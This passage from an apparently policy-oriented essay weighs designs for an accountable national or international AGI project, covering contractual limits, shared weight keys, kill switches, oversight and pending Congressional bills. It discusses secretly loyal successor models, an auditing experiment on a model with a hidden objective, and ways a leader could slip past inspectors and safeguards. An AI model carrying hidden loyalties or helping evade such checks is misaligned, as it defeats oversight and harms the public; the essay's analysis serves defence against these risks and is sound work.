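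Before handing over a model, an independent company can still turn down a contract, insist on conditions or decline to train a version for a particular purpose. Afterward it has much less control. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual, since it could not see the department's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. It could still influence what Claude did only through the training it had already done, and a customer determined to remove that influence could look for a more compliant model.

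Within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In an internal memo that The Information later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". One company's refusal therefore can't keep a use of AI from the government if a competitor is willing to allow it, which is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' worries about automated armies. To prevent that use, several companies would have to refuse together, or Congress would have to prohibit it.

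Anthropic's refusal forced the government to defend its conduct in public. The lawsuit revealed the four-page memo and the friendly follow-up email, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. If the same researchers had worked for a single national project, their objections to surveillance or autonomous weapons would have been an internal personnel matter. The President's appointees could have reassigned them, and there might have been no company left with the money and legal standing to sue.

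## Designs for an accountable central project

A law creating a national AGI project could limit what the project does, who runs it and who else can use its AI. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a very powerful project would keep obeying its checks, and they say in Forethought's note that they have seen no plan that looks nearly robust enough. A written rule would not be enough by itself. The more promising designs leave people outside the project with something its leader needs and cannot quickly replace, such as chips, encryption keys or a working copy of the model.

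### A project that only trains base models

Developers pre-train an AI model on enormous amounts of data to produce a base model, then train it further to make a product such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project might do only the pre-training and safety testing, and share models close to its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. In a more detailed version, the project would also do any further training its own work required, including training AI agents to do AI research. More than five companies would do everything else, from fine-tuning the models to testing them for the dangers of each use.

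The project would decide when to train a larger model and whether it was safe to share. The companies would decide what to build, whom to serve and what to charge, and competition among them should prevent monopoly prices. Hadshar and Davidson also mention barring the project from paying for advertising, investing in media companies or lobbying politicians. Because only the project could increase the computing power used in pre-training, American companies could not race one another at that stage, though they could still race in later training, which accounts for much of the ability of recent reasoning models.

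The main weakness is the exception for research agents. A director who wanted a secretly loyal successor model would need such agents and many chips, and the project would have both. A ban on selling products would not prevent this. The companies would have models slightly behind the best, so they might lack the tools to detect the successor's hidden loyalty.

A director could also punish a company by cutting off its access to the project's models. This would be easy if companies used the model on the project's computers. If each company had its own copy of the weights, the director could withhold the next model but could not take back the current one. However, spies would then have more places to steal the weights from.

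### Oversight, rules and shared decisions

Davidson and colleagues would avoid centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, but they recommend several safeguards if it happens. They prefer a public-private partnership to state ownership. In a partnership, the company's managers keep control of its staff and computers, and the contract can give each side a veto over especially dangerous work. A President who wanted an unlawful model would first have to persuade or compel the company. But the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how much pressure the government can put on a company, and a single merged company would have no competitors to support it in court.

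Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments would supervise the project. Davidson and colleagues want legislators from every major party to be informed about its capabilities, its use of computing power and the instructions it trains its models to follow. That would make it harder for a President to confide only in a few helpful congressional leaders, as officials did with the atomic bomb. But the executive could still send incomplete or misleading reports, so legislators would need their own technical staff and auditors with deep access. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which several teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The teams that could search its training data found the objective, but the team that could only question the model did not.

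The rules on use would forbid officials from using the AI to benefit a person or party, and would require the AI itself to follow the law. Developers could also train it to alert people outside the project if anyone asked for help with a coup. This training would work against an official who could not change the model, but a leader who could retrain the model could undo it.

Davidson and colleagues would divide the training among different teams. One might write the rules for the model's behavior, another might turn them into training data, and a third might run the training. Several people would review all the code. As soon as training ended, the project would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and store it in several safe places. An inspector could then confirm that the model in use was the one the auditors had examined. The fingerprint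 would not reveal a loyalty that someone had built into the model before then. A leader who could put accomplices on every team would defeat the arrangement.

Much therefore depends on who appoints the project's top officials. Davidson and colleagues suggest that appointing or removing them might require the legislature's approval, and that the most important decisions might require the consent of several officials or of the legislature. In the United States, Congress can require Senate confirmation for senior officials, but the Constitution limits its control over removals. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the President could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. If the project were an ordinary executive agency, a President could probably dismiss its director and install an acting one for months. A President would find it harder to replace the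 board of a private partner, which is another reason to prefer a partnership.

Congress would have more influence over particular decisions if it controlled something the project needed to carry them out. For example, it could pay for chips one large training run at a time. Once the project had the chips, though, this funding would give Congress little control over how the project used them.

### International projects

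Foreign governments could hold some powers that a President could not take back by dismissing somebody. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 created a joint American, British and Canadian committee, and it required the United States and Britain to get each other's consent before using the bomb against anyone else. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation, and few of its members knew that the agreement existed. Britain could not easily enforce its right of consent, because the bombs and the factories were in the United States, and it gave up the right in 1948.

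In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it, share its benefits and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development elsewhere, though narrow AI systems could continue. The moratorium would rule out an American national project and every private one. No outside developer could check the consortium, so its members would have to restrain it. The proposal sets aside whether governments would accept such a ban and what rules would enforce it. If the host country seized the laboratory, the other members could respond only with sanctions or force, unless they already held keys or supplies the laboratory needed.

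The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a much more detailed design in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban the largest training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI.

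MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion. He wants several governments to take part because he does not want one country to control superintelligence. He expects a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy would, because each member would fear domination by the others and demand checks. He also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want this than one leader picked at random.

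The argument about the median depends on how votes are weighted. In MacAskill's draft treaty, votes are proportional to shares. The United States would get 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and newer members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and the median vote would always be American.

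Major decisions, such as choosing the company, limiting what the AI may be loyal to and deciding when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes. The United States would need about 15 more votes, and the other founders would have just enough to supply them. But the other founders could not block a decision by themselves, because the United States could get the votes from newer members instead. The list of major decisions omits the appointment of the project's leaders and does not clearly cover the project's own use of its AI, both of which would matter a great deal to a would-be dictator.

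Even the two-thirds rule could fail to stop the United States from making major decisions alone. Companies that bought shares would get no votes, and MacAskill does not specify how to count their shares. If companies bought all 23 and only the other 77 counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds.

MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires two thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, but he leaves this rule out of the draft treaty. The omission matters more than the exact shares. With nine founders, at least six would have to agree, so any four could block a decision the United States wanted. Without the rule, adding member states would mostly give the United States more countries whose votes it could seek.

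MacAskill would back up the voting rules with hardware. Leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, for example with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key so that a chosen number of pieces can reconstruct it and any smaller number reveals nothing. If two pieces are enough, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each country gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. Using a curve that takes six points to determine would require six countries to cooperate. With nine founders, any four could then keep the weights locked by refusing.

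These vetoes are better than votes because they would work even if an American President ignored the treaty. But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a government that seized a working data center might get a usable copy. It could also cut the connection to the kill switches. MacAskill suspects the United States would not accept kill switches in the first place. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. The allies could then shrink the project, but the American chips would keep running.

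The chipmaking countries could also put pressure on the project by refusing to supply the machines and parts that the United States needs to make more chips. No vote in the project could take this power away from them. But a refusal would take time to have an effect, and a project that already had enough chips might not need to give in.

Adding countries to a project can strengthen its internal checks but weaken external ones. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government after a large intelligence explosion. It favors a project with several governments, because the others could oppose one that turned authoritarian. It also proposes fixing each country's voting share in advance, so that none could gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens. But a coalition would have more military power than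 one country and might include the whole chip supply chain, which would leave fewer outsiders able to threaten it.

In both Forethought proposals, the first arrangement is temporary. MacAskill's draft would put off the permanent one until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first. The delay would leave time to think, and perhaps to get good advice from AI. But if progress were very fast, whoever controlled the AI by then could dictate the new terms.

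MacAskill supports his own plan only tentatively. He worries that it is a very unusual way to govern anything, that it would be bureaucratic and make worse decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

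### Several regulated developers

Under Hadshar and Davidson's alternative, several companies would remain, but they would need a central body's approval before training significantly more capable AI. The rules described earlier on cheap access and on selling weights trained with a tenth of the leader's effective computing power would also apply. Customers and rivals would then have capable AI of their own, and no executive could have exclusive access for long.

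A leading company could evade the rule on weights by hiding a better algorithm. Suppose it trains its best model with 10²⁷ operations, using a secret method that makes each operation worth ten ordinary ones. The model's effective computing power is 10²⁸, so the company should sell a model at 10²⁷. If the regulator counts only operations, the company can sell one at 10²⁶, and its rivals will be a hundredfold behind instead of tenfold. Enforcing the rule therefore requires inspectors who understand the company's methods.

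Buying the leader's weights could also make rivals less independent. If the weights contained a secret loyalty, models built on them might inherit it. Rivals would do better to use the purchased model for comparison and auditing, and to keep training their own models.

The approval body would be tempting to capture, because it could centralize AI development without a merger by approving only one company's training runs. But the rejected companies would still have their own staff, chips and lawyers, unlike the losing side of an argument inside a single project, so they could challenge the decision in court while they looked for another way to compete.

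### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026 Congress was considering three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which would create a central project. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

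The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grew, or the inputs used to develop them, and could require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

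These provisions come closest to Hadshar and Davidson's central approval for large training runs. They would also address the danger that an executive replaces the researchers with AI and then builds secret loyalties unobserved. Evaluators would see internal models, and the human oversight rule would keep some researchers in their jobs.

The evaluators would be a much weaker check on the President. They would answer to the Commerce Secretary, whom the President can dismiss, and the White House could learn about a new capability before Congress or the public did. If the government took over the companies, the executive branch would be inspecting its own project. Sending the evaluators' findings directly to legislators from both parties and to independent auditors would help, as Davidson and colleagues recommend for information about AI projects generally.

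The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary power to stop a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process and describes this emergency authority as "targeted", for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But the authority would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months. For over a year, the government could block releases without most of the standards and testing meant to inform the decision. An administration in a dispute with a company could threaten to block its next model, in addition to threatening its contracts.

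Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act puts more limits on this power. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, under which the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. A company might lose 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the restriction again, which is a long time in this industry. But the company could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to prove the case, and then go to court. Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, which should discourage the secret blocking that VandeHei reported.

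Two details of the July version would trouble anyone worried about presidential power. First, the Commerce Secretary would choose the new regulator, apparently without a Senate vote. The regulator would license the private organizations that assess the largest developers, so an administration could favor assessors that do what it wants. Second, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the law would do little about the government's own use of AI. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

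Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and private organizations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A licensing system gives officials more leverage than emergency orders do. To stop a model under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to issue and defend an order, whereas a licensing authority might only have to delay its answer. A deadline for decisions would reduce that leverage. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines a framework in which developers may release a model if the government's evaluators miss their deadline. Under such a rule, though, an understaffed agency would stop very little.

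The choice between government and private evaluators involves a similar trade-off. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government must do the testing at first because an independent private market does not yet exist. That is probably right as far as safety is concerned, but having some evaluators whom the President could not dismiss would better limit the concentration of power.

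Weakening the government's powers would not solve the problem either. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October, and Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would instead permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The ban would outlaw the main purpose of a national project, but the President would nominate the head of the department that enforced it.

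As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three main bills would make a leading company sell cheap access or weights. The bills would give the government more control over developers without giving rivals and customers more AI of their own.

### What would make a powerful project obey

Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards, but they think the safeguards might still prevent most coup attempts, because many people may try to seize power only if they get an easy opportunity. For example, a leader might first consider a coup after asking an unrestricted AI how to achieve some other goal and being told that seizing power was the best way. Denying everyone easy access to such a model might keep the idea from coming up. This is a good argument about opportunists, but it does not apply to a leader who wanted power from the start.

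Other people's interests offer more protection against that leader. Companies that made money by adapting the project's models would resist losing access to them, legislators would resist losing information, and allies would resist giving up their keys. They would have to act while the project still needed them. Safeguards can give them warning, since a leader preparing a coup must first dismiss the code reviewers, turn away the inspectors or move the weights out of the shared system. Congress could make a response more likely by having the project's funding lapse unless inspectors regularly certified that the project was following its rules. Without that certification, the President would need a new law to keep the project going, and Congress could protect itself by not passing one.

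Safeguards are also more likely to last if they interfere little with the work. A security procedure that doubles the time an experiment takes will be the first thing dropped in a crisis with China. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to work on less burdensome versions now, so that a leader who later removes them will find it harder to explain why.

Their last argument is for adopting the rules early. Even powerful people have reason to prevent a seizure of power while nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt one, but a President who already controls a project has much less reason. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but neither party can know who will be President after January 2029. Both might therefore accept strict limits on a central project if the limits took effect on that date. President Trump would have to sign the law, or two thirds of each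 chamber would have to override his veto. If Aschenbrenner is right about the timing, AGI could arrive before the limits take effect.
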